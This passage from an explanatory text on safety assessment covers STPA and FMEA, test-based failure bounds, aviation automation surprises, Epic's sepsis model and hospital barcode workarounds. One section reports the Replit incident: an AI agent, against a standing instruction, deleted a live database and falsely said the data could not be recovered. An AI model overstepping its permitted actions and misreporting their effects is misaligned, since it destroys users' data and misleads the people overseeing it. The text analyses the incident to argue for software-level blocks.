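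An STPA team first names the losses and hazards it wants to prevent. It then draws a control structure, a diagram of who or what controls each process and what feedback comes back. For every command in the diagram, the team considers four ways in which it could be unsafe. Here they are for the warfarin aid, whose "command" is its dose recommendation:

| Kind of unsafe action | Example |
|---|---|
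| Not giving it | The INR is so high that the aid rejects it as a typing error and shows no dose, and the pharmacist takes the blank to mean "no change" |
| Giving it | The aid recommends the usual dose to a patient who has just started an antibiotic that strengthens warfarin, prescribed at another clinic |
| Giving it too early, too late or in the wrong order | The aid recommends a dose before today's INR arrives, using last month's |
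| Stopping it too soon or continuing it too long | The aid keeps a new patient on the higher starting dose after the INR has reached its target |

Each entry has to name a context, because a command that was always dangerous would never have been included in the design. "The aid recommends the usual dose" describes something harmless until the team adds that the patient is taking the antibiotic. The team also links each entry to a hazard, here bleeding or clotting, and then looks for chains of events that could lead to it. In the antibiotic example, the chain involves missing feedback, because the other clinic has no way to send its prescription to the aid.

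In all four examples, the software could be doing exactly what its specification required. An FMEA team checking the aid's parts for breakdowns would find a crashed server or a corrupted record, but could easily miss these four problems. A thoughtful FMEA team might still list some of them. The methods differ in what they prompt people to think about.

The methods also treat safeguards differently. In FMEA, a failure that the pharmacist would probably catch gets a low score for difficulty of detection and moves down the list. In STPA, the team analyses the worst case, so it keeps an unsafe action on the list even if a safeguard exists. This guards against relying too much on the pharmacist, but leaves the team with a long list and no estimate of which entries are likely.

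Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison with older methods, STPA found all the accident scenarios that the others found and many more, at a lower cost. The claim is promising, but they are assessing their own method and cite workshop presentations as evidence. They also describe the four categories as provably complete, meaning that any unsafe command will fit one of them. A team can still fail to think of a context, and a team that did not know about the other clinic would not have found the antibiotic by filling in a table.

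### How much the teams miss

Shebl and colleagues tested FMEA in two large teaching hospitals in the same English health service trust. In 2009 a team at each hospital analysed how staff prescribe, give and monitor two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. The teams mapped the process well. One of the researchers spent two weeks shadowing pharmacists on the wards, and her flowchart had the same main steps as theirs. But the teams agreed much less about how the process could fail. Each listed 50 failures, and only 17 appeared on both lists.

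The researchers then compared the lists with incidents that staff had reported over the previous three years. The teams had foreseen the kind of incident involved in 13 of the 22 relevant cases. Of the other nine, seven were omitted doses, the most common type of incident in the database, and two were prescriptions for the wrong route into the body. Ward staff know that patients sometimes miss a dose, but the teams seem to have concentrated on what could go wrong when a nurse gives the drug and overlooked the case in which nobody gives it. The first of STPA's four questions covers that case and might have helped these teams, though this is only a guess.

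The scores were no better than the lists. The teams expected most failures to recur at least once a month, while the staff who reported similar incidents mostly expected them about once a year. The one failure that a team expected every three or four days was rated "rare" in the incident reports.

With only 22 incidents, the share foreseen could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 to nearly 80 percent. The database is also a poor standard. Shebl and colleagues cite a comparison in which hospital reporting systems picked up about 6 percent of the harmful events found by reviewing patients' records. The teams may therefore have been right about some failures that nobody reported. Incomplete reporting does not explain why their lists left out omitted doses, though, since those were in the database.

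Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, studied a London warfarin service much like the one in the example, where pharmacists used dosing software. They ran two workshops on the same day with different staff. Each had three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer, and both used the same facilitators and map of the work. One group spent six hours on a health-care version of FMEA, and the other spent two hours on a structured "what if" exercise, in which facilitators went through the map asking what would happen if each step went wrong.

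The FMEA group found 72 risks and the "what if" group found 61. Only 17 of the 61 had a clear match on the FMEA list, and another 11 had a partial one. Of the 12 risks that the FMEA group rated most severe and wanted to pursue, none had a full match on the other list, and seven had no match at all, including writing down the wrong dose and failing to make sure the patient understood a new dose.

The overlap gives a rough estimate of how many risks both groups missed. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake, marking and releasing one catch and then checking how many fish in a second catch are marked. With partial matches counted as half, the FMEA group found 37 percent of the risks on the other list. If it found the same share of all risks, its 72 risks imply a total of about 195. Potts and colleagues used a slightly corrected formula and got 190. The two groups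 together found about 110, so about 80 risks were probably on neither list.

This estimate is uncertain because the 37 percent could be anywhere from 26 to 49 percent, which puts the total between about 150 and 280. The method also assumes that all risks are equally easy to find. Both groups will tend to find the obvious ones, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. But the groups may also describe the same problem so differently that nobody counts it as a match, which makes the estimate too high.

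The service's earlier investigations of its own incidents reveal some of the missing risks. They had identified communication with family doctors and other services as a central problem, but it hardly appeared on either list. Neither group mentioned needle injuries, or mismatches between the electronic record and the paper one that patients carried. Both largely ignored the reliability of the machine that measures the INR. The FMEA group did bring up patients' understanding of their treatment, but "parked" it because it did not fit the procedure, and never returned to it.

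Potts and colleagues attribute much of this to the map, which covered only the work under the service's own control, so the groups did not look at what happened when patients moved between services. They advise teams to write down issues that seem out of scope and review the list regularly, in case the scope is wrong.

### What the defenders say

*A Case Study on Improving Intensive Care Unit (ICU) Services Reliability* credits FMEA with a high capability to identify "all potential failure modes". Its teams listed 378 potential failures at one hospital and 184 at another. The length of these lists doesn't show that they are complete, and nobody can tell what is missing without a second team's list or a set of incidents to compare them with.

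A better defence is that discussing potential failures is worthwhile even if the resulting list is incomplete. Shebl and colleagues accept this, and suggest that teams could discuss the failures without scoring them. In the study by Potts and colleagues, all ten participants thought the workshops had identified realistic hazards. Nine wanted more time, and the six-hour FMEA was shorter than its advocates recommend, so a full-length one might have found more.

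But time for this kind of analysis is hard to find. *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* reports on a six-month trial in hospital care for children and adolescents. Staff proposed 19 topics and completed analyses of eight. They dropped seven of the other 11 because the participants had no time.

Another answer is to keep correcting the list after release. *Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident-driven FMEA feedback loops* describes a pilot scheme in which a safety officer checked whether each incident report revealed a failure missing from the existing analysis. This would have caught the omitted doses, but it works only after a failure has happened and staff have reported it.

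An assessor with one day would probably do best to split the team into two groups that list failure modes separately and compare their lists only at the end. The overlap between the lists gives a rough indication of how many failure modes both groups missed, which a single group cannot provide however long it works.

### What a clean test can show

Testing can catch failures that nobody thought of, because a tester can see a failure without having predicted it. But the number of cases tested limits what it can catch. Suppose the warfarin aid gives a dangerous recommendation in a fraction *p* of cases. The chance that a test of *n* independent cases shows none is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The largest failure rate still reasonably compatible with a clean test is the one that makes this chance 5 percent. For small *p*, the chance is close to *e*^(−*np*), and *e*^(−3) is almost exactly 0.05, so *np* is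 about 3 and *p* is about 3/*n*.

By the rule of three, after *n* cases without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. Testing 300 cases without a failure therefore supports only a rate below 1 in 100. To support a rate below 1 in 10,000, the tester needs about 30,000 cases without a failure, which would take 300 working days to collect at a clinic that sees 100 warfarin patients a day. If one failure turns up, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n* and the tester needs about 47,000 cases.

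Even with a bound of 1 in 10,000, a service that uses the aid 1,000 times a day could see a dangerous dose every ten days.

The rule also depends on conditions that testers often fail to meet. The cases must be independent, which 30,000 recommendations for the same 300 patients are not. Testers must know the right dose for each case, or they will count wrong recommendations as correct. The cases must also represent the patients who will use the aid. If one patient in a hundred has kidney failure, 30,000 cases include only about 300 such patients, and the test can show only that the failure rate for them is below 1 in 100.

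The bound no longer holds when the users or conditions change, because the old cases don't represent the new ones. A clinic that starts treating children has no clean cases for children. The bound also doesn't carry over to a new version of the software, even if the change looks unrelated, as happened with a computer on the Boeing 777.

### Malaysia Airlines flight 124

On 1 August 2005, a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 was climbing through about 38,000 feet on its way from Perth to Kuala Lumpur when the pilots' displays showed warnings that it was close to flying too slowly and too fast at the same time. The nose pitched up and the aircraft climbed to about 41,000 feet, while its indicated speed fell from 270 to 158 knots and the stall warning went off. The captain disconnected the autopilot and pushed the nose down. The automatic throttle then added power, and the aircraft pitched up and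 climbed again. The crew flew back to Perth by hand and landed safely.

*In-flight upset event, 240 km north-west of Perth, WA* (2007), a report by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), traces the upset to the unit that sends the flight computers data on the aircraft's motion. The unit had six accelerometers, and its software was meant to ignore any that failed, so airlines could keep flying with a faulty one and replace the unit when convenient.

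In June 2001, four years before flight 124, accelerometer number 5 failed. Most failed accelerometers read zero, but this one gave high readings. The software excluded it, as designed, and the aircraft's maintenance computer recorded the failure. The unit restarted whenever the aircraft's electrical system was turned off and on. Because of a programming error, the software did not check the record of failed sensors at startup, so it no longer treated number 5 as faulty. This did no harm until number 6 failed on flight 124. The software then excluded number 6 and went back to using number 5's false high readings.

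The unit could tolerate either sensor failure alone, so an analysis that took one failure at a time would have found both harmless. Even with two failed accelerometers, four other units in the manufacturer's records had not sent out false data. For the upset to happen, one accelerometer had to fail with high readings, the unit had to restart, and a second accelerometer then had to fail while the first was still reading high.

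Boeing and the unit's manufacturer had tested the software against its specification, to the required standard. Nobody had thought of this sequence when writing the specification, so no test included it. More random testing probably would not have found it either.

The error had been in the program from the beginning, but in version 3 other functions happened to suppress its effect. In December 1998 the manufacturer released version 4, which revised those functions to make the unit easier to repair and so exposed the error. Good experience with version 3 was therefore no evidence about how version 4 would behave. The error remained in every version up to the one on flight 124.

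The flight computer limited the first pitch-up by comparing the unit's figures with those of a backup unit and choosing a middle value. Boeing had added this function to deal with false outputs from the main unit. Analysis and testing during development then indicated that such outputs could not occur, and Boeing judged the function unnecessary but kept it. Boeing's other aircraft had a checklist for unreliable airspeed, but the 777 did not, because Boeing had designed the unit to prevent that problem. The crew of flight 124 therefore had to work out for themselves which instruments to believe. As with the 737 MAX, the designers had not considered what a false sensor reading would look like from the cockpit.

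Within a month the US regulator ordered all 777 operators to go back to version 3. The manufacturer later produced a corrected version, and this time its testers made several internal parts fail and then switched the power off and on. Boeing added the missing checklist in December 2006. A team looking for failure modes can think of rare sequences of events like this one, which testers can then recreate in an afternoon. For any system that is supposed to keep a record of its own faults, a reasonable test is to make one sensor fail, restart the system, and then make another sensor fail.

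### Epic's sepsis model

The failure on Flight 124 was so rare that almost no test would have found it. A widely used hospital model, by contrast, failed often, but its developer's evaluation did not show how often.

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a US company that makes electronic health records, released a model that uses a patient's record to calculate the risk of sepsis and alerts staff when it is high. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Researchers usually judge such a model by its area under the curve (AUC), the chance that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1. Epic had reported AUCs between 0.76 and 0.83 from three sites.

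*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Sepsis occurred in 7 percent of them, and the model's AUC was 0.63. At the usual alert setting, it caught 33 percent of the patients with sepsis, and only 12 percent of its alerts were correct, according to the summary in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies with more than 900,000 cases and found a similar AUC of 0.65.

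Epic disputed the Michigan result, Jercich reported at the time in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The two sides had partly measured different things. One of the researchers said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which hospitals assign for payment. The researcher called these codes an imprecise guide to whether and when a patient became ill.

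The model also used doctors' orders for antibiotics as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics often suspects an infection already, so an alert based on that order comes too late to be much use. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* cites an analysis in which the model identified high-risk patients in 87 percent of cases overall. This fell to 63 percent on data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53 percent on data from before anyone ordered a blood culture. Adding more test cases would not have fixed this, because the developer was counting late alerts as successes.

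In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis predictor. It uses a different kind of model, and each hospital can tune it on its own past patients. Three evaluations appeared in 2026. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluates it in live use at four US health systems. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports on a trial at the Mass General Brigham hospitals in the Boston area, which recorded the scores without showing them to staff. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports on three other Boston-area hospitals, where the scores were also hidden from staff but the model was not locally tuned.

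The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, so researchers can either grade it once per hospital stay, usually by the highest score, or grade each score by whether sepsis followed within a few hours.

| Evaluation | Hospital visits | Tuned locally | AUC per visit | AUC per score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues | 227,091 | Yes | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.75 to 0.86 (next 4 hours) |
| Dutta and colleagues | 198,494 | Yes | 0.89 | 0.84 (next 8 hours) |
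| Tuttle and colleagues | 31,951 | No | 0.86 | 0.62 (next 8 hours) |

Wong and colleagues ran both versions on the same patients, and the new version did better at every site and alert setting. It also kept most of its accuracy when they counted only scores from before a doctor had ordered antibiotics, cultures or a lactate test (a common early check for sepsis). When Dutta and colleagues used only scores from before the first lactate order, they found a larger drop, from 0.89 to 0.75.

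The figures per visit still overstate the model's accuracy. Tuttle and colleagues graded each patient with sepsis by the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began, which ignored any earlier false alarms. Patients without sepsis usually went home within hours, which left little time for a false alarm. There were six false alerts for every true one when counted by visit, and 24 when counted by score. Their AUC of 0.62 is well below those in the other two evaluations, and the lack of local tuning may explain part of the gap. But all three evaluations found many false alerts. At a setting that caught 60 percent of sepsis cases, between 74 and 87 percent of the patients flagged in the hospitals Wong and colleagues studied did not have sepsis.

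Hospitals often mute repeated alerts for several hours to spare their staff. When Wong and colleagues simulated this, the number of alerts fell substantially, but the remaining ones were no more accurate. Tuttle and colleagues found that muting lowered the AUC to 0.53, hardly better than guessing. An early false alarm would mute the model for eight hours, sometimes just as the patient was becoming septic. STPA is meant to find this kind of failure, in which the model and the muting rule each work as intended but together miss patients because an alert that comes too early prevents one that would have come at the right time.

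Results also depend on how sepsis is defined. When Dutta and colleagues applied three standard definitions to the same patients, the number of cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832 and the AUC from 0.85 to 0.94. In Wong and colleagues' study, the score threshold needed to detect 60 percent of cases was 14 at one hospital and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many patients or overwhelm its staff with alerts. At Michigan, 30 percent of the patients with sepsis met the definition within an hour of arrival and before a blood count was available, which is too early for the model to produce a reliable score.

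By August 2025, 95 health-care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, according to Epic, and more than 100 organisations were still using the first. A hospital choosing a version or an alert setting can run the model silently for a few months, as the Boston hospitals did. Its staff should settle on a definition of sepsis beforehand, apply the muting rule they intend to use, and count an alert as a success only if it came before a doctor began treating the patient.

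## Finding the situations in which automation surprises its operators

An automation surprise can happen even when every part of a system is working as designed. Pilots describing such incidents to Woods and Sarter asked questions like "What is it doing now?" and "How did I get into this mode?" An assessor can predict many of these surprises before release by comparing the system's logic with what its operators know and see.

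### Three conditions for a surprise

Woods and Sarter found that surprises are most likely when three conditions coincide: the system acts without an immediately preceding command from its user, the user doesn't fully understand how it works in that situation, and the system gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next.

A pilot who has just pressed a button watches for the result. But if the automation makes a change by itself several minutes later, the pilot has no particular reason to be looking at that moment. Unless the pilot understands the automation's logic well enough to predict the change, noticing it depends on a display that attracts attention.

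Suppose a controller clears an aircraft to climb to a new altitude. The pilot enters the altitude, and near the target the autopilot switches by itself into a "capture" mode to level the aircraft off. The controller then assigns a lower altitude. The pilot enters the lower altitude, but the aircraft keeps climbing because the autopilot does not respond to new entries in capture mode.

Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe, in *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, asked airline pilots to explain this event and four others, and analysed 178 questionnaires. Of the pilots given the capture problem, 49 percent gave only correct explanations. The figure was 83 percent for an aircraft that overshot the radio beam leading to the runway, which also happens to pilots flying by hand, and 21 percent for an aircraft that missed altitude restrictions on a descent calculated by its flight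 computer. Pilots with more flying experience did not give better explanations.

The capture problem also shows how mode errors have changed. Psychologists first studied these errors on devices such as word processors, which changed mode only when the user did something. A pilot can now make a mode error without having forgotten anything, because the machine can change mode on its own after the pilot last checked.

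### Why crews notice late

Crews usually discover a surprise from the aircraft's behaviour. According to Woods and Sarter, they see the aircraft fly past the point where it should have started descending, or climb through the altitude where it should have levelled off. The cockpit displays the active modes as short abbreviations, which show the current setting but not what will happen next. One pilot complained, "Unless you stare at it, changes can creep in," but a pilot who is sure that the aircraft is in the right mode has little reason to watch the display that closely.

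Trippe and Mauro (2015), in *Understanding Automation Surprise*, searched a US database of voluntary safety reports for airline flights in 2012 and found 234 that described a surprise. In 64 percent of them, the aircraft's speed or position had changed substantially without the crew noticing. In another 9 percent, the crew caught an unexpected control movement before it had much effect on the flight. Air traffic controllers were the first to notice 63 percent of the course deviations. More than half of the surprises happened during arrival and approach, when crews are busy and the aircraft is close to the ground.

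These percentages probably overstate how often crews in ordinary flying are late to notice a surprise. Pilots seldom report a mode change that they spot and correct in two seconds, but they have good reason to report straying from their assigned course, because filing can protect them from a penalty. Still, the reports show that the displays often fail to alert crews to surprises.

### Listing the changes that nobody commanded

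An assessor can look for these situations with a table of the system's states. The procedure has four steps:

1. List every state the system can be in, including "off" and "failed".
2. List every way out of each state, and mark the changes that can happen without a command at that moment. The system might reach a target, a sensor reading might cross a limit, a part might fail, or an earlier entry might take effect.
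3. Write down exactly what the operator would see, hear and feel at each change.
4. Compare what the system does with what the operator can tell.

Asaf Degani, one of the researchers who reconstructed the Lion Air flight, developed a formal version of this comparison with the engineer Michael Heymann. It checks whether the display shows the wrong machine state, offers a mode that is unavailable, or hides what can trigger a change.

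An autothrottle moves an aircraft's throttles to hold a chosen speed. An imaginary one has three states: SPEED, in which it moves the throttles, HOLD, in which it leaves them where they are, and off. A word on the pilot's display shows the state. The designer has connected the display to the computer that instructs the throttle motor, but not to the motor itself.

| Change | Trigger | What the pilot sees and hears | Fault |
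|---|---|---|---|
| Off to SPEED | The pilot presses the button | "SPEED" appears | None |
| Stays off | The pilot presses the button, but a speed sensor has failed | The button's "ready" light is on before and after | Offers an unavailable mode |
| SPEED to HOLD | The throttles reach idle in a descent | "HOLD" replaces "SPEED" without notice | Hides the trigger |
| SPEED to off | The pilot presses the disconnect button | "SPEED" disappears and a tone sounds | None |
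| SPEED to off | The motor overheats and disconnects | "SPEED" stays on and there is no tone | Wrong about the state |

The quiet disconnection in the last row meets all three conditions. Nobody commanded it, the pilot probably does not know that the word does not depend on the motor's state, and the display does not change.

Suppose it happens in a descent, with the throttles nearly closed. When the aircraft levels off, it needs more thrust, but nothing adds it. If the speed falls from 140 knots by one knot per second and the stall warning sounds at 110, the pilot has 30 seconds before the warning. A pilot who notices at 120 knots has only 10 seconds left, and jet engines take several seconds to build up thrust from idle.

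The designer can fix this row by connecting the word to the motor and sounding the tone at every disconnection. Testers can then disconnect the motor during a simulated descent, without warning, and time how long the pilots take to notice. In the HOLD row, the display is correct after the change but gives no warning beforehand, so it needs a different fix, such as a message a few seconds before the change.

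The table grows quickly for larger systems. Five subsystems with six modes each have 7,776 possible combinations. Many will be impossible or harmless, but nobody will check them all by hand. Degani and Heymann's method helps because it lets a computer compare a model of the machine with a model of what the user knows. An assessor without such software could start with the subsystems that can change mode by themselves.

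A table that covers only the machine's own changes will also miss surprises that start with a pilot's mistake. Trippe and Mauro identified what triggered the surprise in 213 of their reports, and in 66 percent of those it was a pilot error. About half of these errors happened while pilots were carrying out a controller's instructions. Often the automation did what the pilots had programmed, and they noticed the error only when the aircraft went somewhere unexpected. The assessor should therefore add rows for the wrong entries pilots are likely to make, noting when each would take effect and whether the display would reveal the error before then.

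### What pilots knew about their flight computer

A display can be correct in every row and still surprise pilots who do not know what its labels imply. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, tested this with the Boeing 737-300's flight management system, a computer that can fly a programmed route and control speed and altitude.

Twenty airline pilots each flew an hour-long trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a training simulator. The researchers had built the trip around problems that pilots reported in an earlier survey. Fourteen of the twenty had flown computerised cockpits in service, for about 1,000 hours on average, and six were finishing their training on the aircraft. An instructor played both the other pilot and air traffic control. The researchers watched what the pilots did and asked them questions during quiet periods.

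Fewer than six of the 20 pilots had difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route or setting up a holding pattern. More than 14 had trouble with each of seven less familiar tasks, one of which was abandoning a take-off at 40 knots. Below 64 knots, this aircraft's autothrottle pushes the throttles to take-off thrust and will push them forward again if the pilot pulls them back. At 64 knots, it changes mode by itself and leaves them where they are.

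Just before take-off, the researchers asked the pilots how they would abort the take-off at 40 knots. Sixteen said they would pull the throttles back, reverse the engines and brake, but did not mention disconnecting the autothrottle. When the researchers asked about it directly, three of them realised they had left it out. Four pilots gave the right answer immediately, but one of them did not know why disconnecting it mattered. The display labels both modes correctly, but only five pilots could name the two labels they should expect to see.

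The pilots also had trouble getting out of the automatic approach mode, which they might need to do quickly to avoid another aircraft. Three pilots knew all three ways to do it, and seven knew none. Another seven named a method that would work and at least one that would not, so they could lose time in an emergency by trying the wrong one first.

The researchers also switched off the simulated glideslope signal, the radio beam that guides an aircraft down to the runway. The pointer and guidance bars disappeared from the display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at the display. Sarter and Woods conclude that removing a symbol is a poor way to announce a fault.

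Experience helped with some tasks. After entering a new target, five of the six trainees forgot at least once to switch on the mode that would use it, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots. But the two groups differed greatly on only three tasks. Some pilots also discovered gaps in their knowledge, including one who said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this."

The study was small, and the researchers chose its tasks to expose known problems, so the results do not show how often pilots make mistakes in normal flying. The take-off result also comes from pilots' answers to a question, and a pilot who was actually stopping might feel the throttles move and hold them back, as two participants said they would. The more important result is that pilots can manage routine flights for years without discovering what they don't know, because unusual situations are rare.

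Mauro and colleagues suggest teaching pilots what each mode controls, where it gets its data, what its target is, and what it will do when it reaches or misses that target. An assessor could ask a few typical users about the same four points for every uncommanded change in the state table.

### Automation that compensates silently

Automation can also hide a problem without changing mode, as the autopilots did in the China Airlines and ATR-72 accidents that Sheridan and Nadler describe. The accident reports show that the two crews had very different amounts of time.

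China Airlines flight 006 was cruising at 41,000 feet on 19 February 1985 when its right outer engine lost power. The thrust from the other engines turned the aircraft to the right, and the autopilot corrected by rolling it to the left. A pilot would also use the rudder, but this autopilot could not. As the aircraft slowed, the autopilot had to turn the control wheel further and further to the left. The NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) gives the figures from the flight recorder:

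| Time | Control wheel | Aircraft's bank |
|---|---|---|
| 10:12:30 | 7° left | 2° left |
| 10:13:10 | About 20° left | 3° left |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9° left, the autopilot's limit | 3° left |
| 10:13:58 | At or near the limit | Level |
| 10:14:33 | About 22° left | 23° right |
| 10:14:50 | 20° left, captain disconnects the autopilot | 64° right |

For more than a minute, the bank looked almost normal while the autopilot applied more and more control until it reached its limit. The wheel was the clearest sign of trouble, but the captain was not holding it and did not normally check it when scanning his instruments. He was watching the falling airspeed and disconnected the autopilot to get the nose down faster. The aircraft rolled over and fell about 31,000 feet in under two and a half minutes, losing parts of its tail. The captain regained control after it came out of the clouds. Two of the 274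 people aboard were seriously injured.

The NTSB found that the autopilot had "effectively masked" the approaching loss of control, but it put most of the blame on the captain. According to his training manual, he should have corrected with the rudder and disconnected the autopilot soon after losing an engine. Crews on two earlier flights had lost power in the same engine without losing control. Because the autopilot gave no warning, the captain didn't know when the last 50 seconds began that it could correct no further. But the lack of warning doesn't explain what happened during those 50 seconds, when an instrument right beside the airspeed indicator showed the bank growing.

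American Eagle flight 4184, an ATR-72, crashed at Roselawn, Indiana, on 31 October 1994, killing all 64 passengers and four crew. It had been circling in freezing drizzle while waiting to land at Chicago. A ridge of ice formed on the wing behind the rubber strips that inflate to break ice off. When the crew retracted the flaps during a descent, the autopilot raised the nose and the airflow began to separate near the right aileron, one of the hinged surfaces that roll the aircraft. According to the FAA's *Avions de Transport Regional 72-212*, the ailerons began to move to the right, and about half a second later they swung sharply and the autopilot disconnected. Within several seconds the aircraft had rolled to 77 degrees.

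A week after the crash, the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1994) suggested that the autopilot could hide the start of this instability by countering the changing forces until they passed a threshold. The FAA later prohibited autopilot use when there were signs of severe icing, because the autopilot may mask what a pilot would feel through the controls. The flight recorder did not measure the force on the control wheel, so it is uncertain how much the autopilot hid on this flight. Half a second is too short for a pilot to use a warning, and the NTSB was not certain that a pilot flying by hand could have recovered.

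Others could have given the crew the knowledge they lacked. After a similar incident in 1988, the FAA had banned autopilot use in icing on the smaller ATR-42. It lifted the ban for aircraft fitted with small fins that smooth the airflow over the wing. The ATR-72 had the fins from the start, so the ban never applied to it. The NTSB's *In-Flight Icing Encounter and Loss of Control* (1996) blamed the manufacturer for not telling airlines all it knew about how freezing rain affected the aircraft's handling and autopilot. French investigators disagreed and pointed to the crew's use of the flaps and cockpit distractions.

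A state table that listed only mode changes would miss both accidents, because each autopilot stayed engaged while the trouble grew. The assessor should therefore add a row for every limit the automation can reach, and record what the operator would see when the automation had used half, nine-tenths and all of its range.

### Better displays and what they cost

In a good human crew, a pilot who needed more and more effort to keep the wings level would say so. Woods and Sarter want displays to give the same kind of information when the automation is having difficulty, is close to its limit, or is issuing commands that conflict with a pilot's on the same control surface.

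They also want displays to draw attention to mode changes, show what should happen next, and let pilots spot abnormalities at a glance. The moving map in modern cockpits already does much of this for the route, because pilots can see where the aircraft is about to turn. Climbs and descents are harder to show because they also depend on speed and time. Trippe and Mauro similarly ask for displays of the predicted flight path, which would let pilots catch a programming error before the aircraft acts on it.

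Graded warnings start quietly and become stronger as the automation gets closer to its limit. On flight 006, an alarm that sounded only at the limit would have come 67 seconds before the captain disconnected the autopilot. A first message at 20 degrees of wheel would have come about 100 seconds before the disconnection, while the aircraft was still banked slightly to the left. The message might have read that the autopilot was holding a lot of left wheel.

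The drawback is more nuisance alerts, because turbulence could also push the wheel past 20 degrees. If it did so on one flight in 100, and a real loss of control threatened on one in a million, pilots would get 10,000 nuisance messages for every useful one. Requiring the wheel to stay past 20 degrees for ten seconds would remove many of these messages but shorten the warning by ten seconds.

Woods and Sarter warn against adding an alarm for each surprise, because every new signal competes with the existing ones. They give the example of a sound that plays whenever the automation adjusts the aircraft's trim, when most adjustments would be routine. An alert can also distract a crew dealing with something worse, as the stick shaker may have done on the Lion Air flight. Woods and Sarter's proposals are untested design goals, and the choice of thresholds and sounds is left to trials with crews.

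Detecting the cause earlier would be a better remedy than a cockpit warning when the autopilot disconnects, which would not have given the ATR-72 crew enough time. The NTSB describes a probe that measures the airflow just above the wing and can detect when it separates, even when ice is present. The manufacturer had tested one on an ATR-72 in January 1994, nine months before the crash.

### An AI agent that deleted a live database

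AI agents, which use a language model and software tools to carry out a series of steps, surprise people in a similar way. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's agent and had told it to make no more changes without his permission. According to his public posts, the agent then ran a command that wiped the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, and told him that the data could not be recovered. Lemkin tried Replit's restore function anyway, and it worked. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable.

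All three conditions were present. The agent acted without a command and against a standing instruction. Lemkin misunderstood the system because he expected the instruction to prevent such actions, when it was only text for the model to take into account and nothing in the software blocked the deletion. Feedback was weak because he learned of the deletion afterwards and relied on the agent's messages, one of which was wrong about recovery. The agent also generated an explanation that it had "panicked", but a language model can produce such a sentence whatever caused the deletion.

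The conditions explain why Lemkin was surprised, but not why the agent ran the command or why a single command could erase live data. The last problem was easier to fix. Masad announced that Replit would separate development databases from live ones, which limits the damage from a surprise. He said Replit was also working on a planning mode, which would let users work with the agent without the risk of uncommanded changes.

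Nobody can list every state of a language model, so an assessor can adapt the state table by listing the commands that the agent's tools allow it to run. For each command, the assessor records whether the agent can run it without approval, what the user sees beforehand, and whether the user can undo it. The software should block any command that the agent can run without approval or notice and that the user cannot undo, because an instruction in the chat may not stop the agent from running it.

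## Predicting and tracking how users change a system's use

A state table covers what a machine can do without a command, but its users will also do things that the designer never planned. An assessor can predict many of these by asking where the intended use takes someone time or effort. Users may work around a rule that slows them down, rely on the system in situations it cannot handle, or act on a suggestion that somebody was supposed to check first. They may also ignore the system, which Parasuraman and Riley called disuse.

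### Workarounds in barcode medication systems

Many hospitals use barcodes to stop nurses giving a drug to the wrong patient. The nurse scans the patient's wristband and the drug's packaging, and a computer compares both with the prescription. If they don't match, the computer alerts the nurse, who can correct the mistake or override the alert and record a reason.

Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008), in *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, studied five hospitals between 2003 and 2006. They watched and interviewed nurses, sat in on staff meetings, and analysed a month of override records from four hospitals, covering more than 300,000 doses. They found 15 kinds of workaround. Some nurses skipped a step, such as scanning the wristband, and others recorded a drug as given before the patient had swallowed it. Some stuck spare copies of patients' barcodes to doorframes,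 carts and supply cupboards, or wore them on their sleeves. The system accepts these copies, even though scanning one doesn't confirm which patient is in the bed.

Nurses gave 10.3 percent of doses without a confirming scan of the drug, and overrode the patient check 4.2 percent of the time. Most of the reasons they recorded were practical:

| Recorded reason | Overrides in one month |
|---|---|
| The drug's barcode would not scan, with no further explanation | 24,620 |
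| The drug's barcode was missing or unreadable | 5,062 |
| The patient's wristband was missing or unreadable | 3,631 |
| A battery or other equipment had failed | 1,909 |
| The pharmacy had sent a different dose or form of the drug | 1,098 |
| The patient was in isolation, off the ward or in an emergency | 962 |
| The nurse saw no need to scan | 4 |

Nurses have a motive not to write down that scanning was unnecessary, and Koppel and colleagues warn that the recorded reasons do not measure how common each cause is. But the researchers saw many of the same problems themselves, including barcodes made unreadable by labels reminding staff to scan them, dead batteries, and carts too big for patients' rooms.

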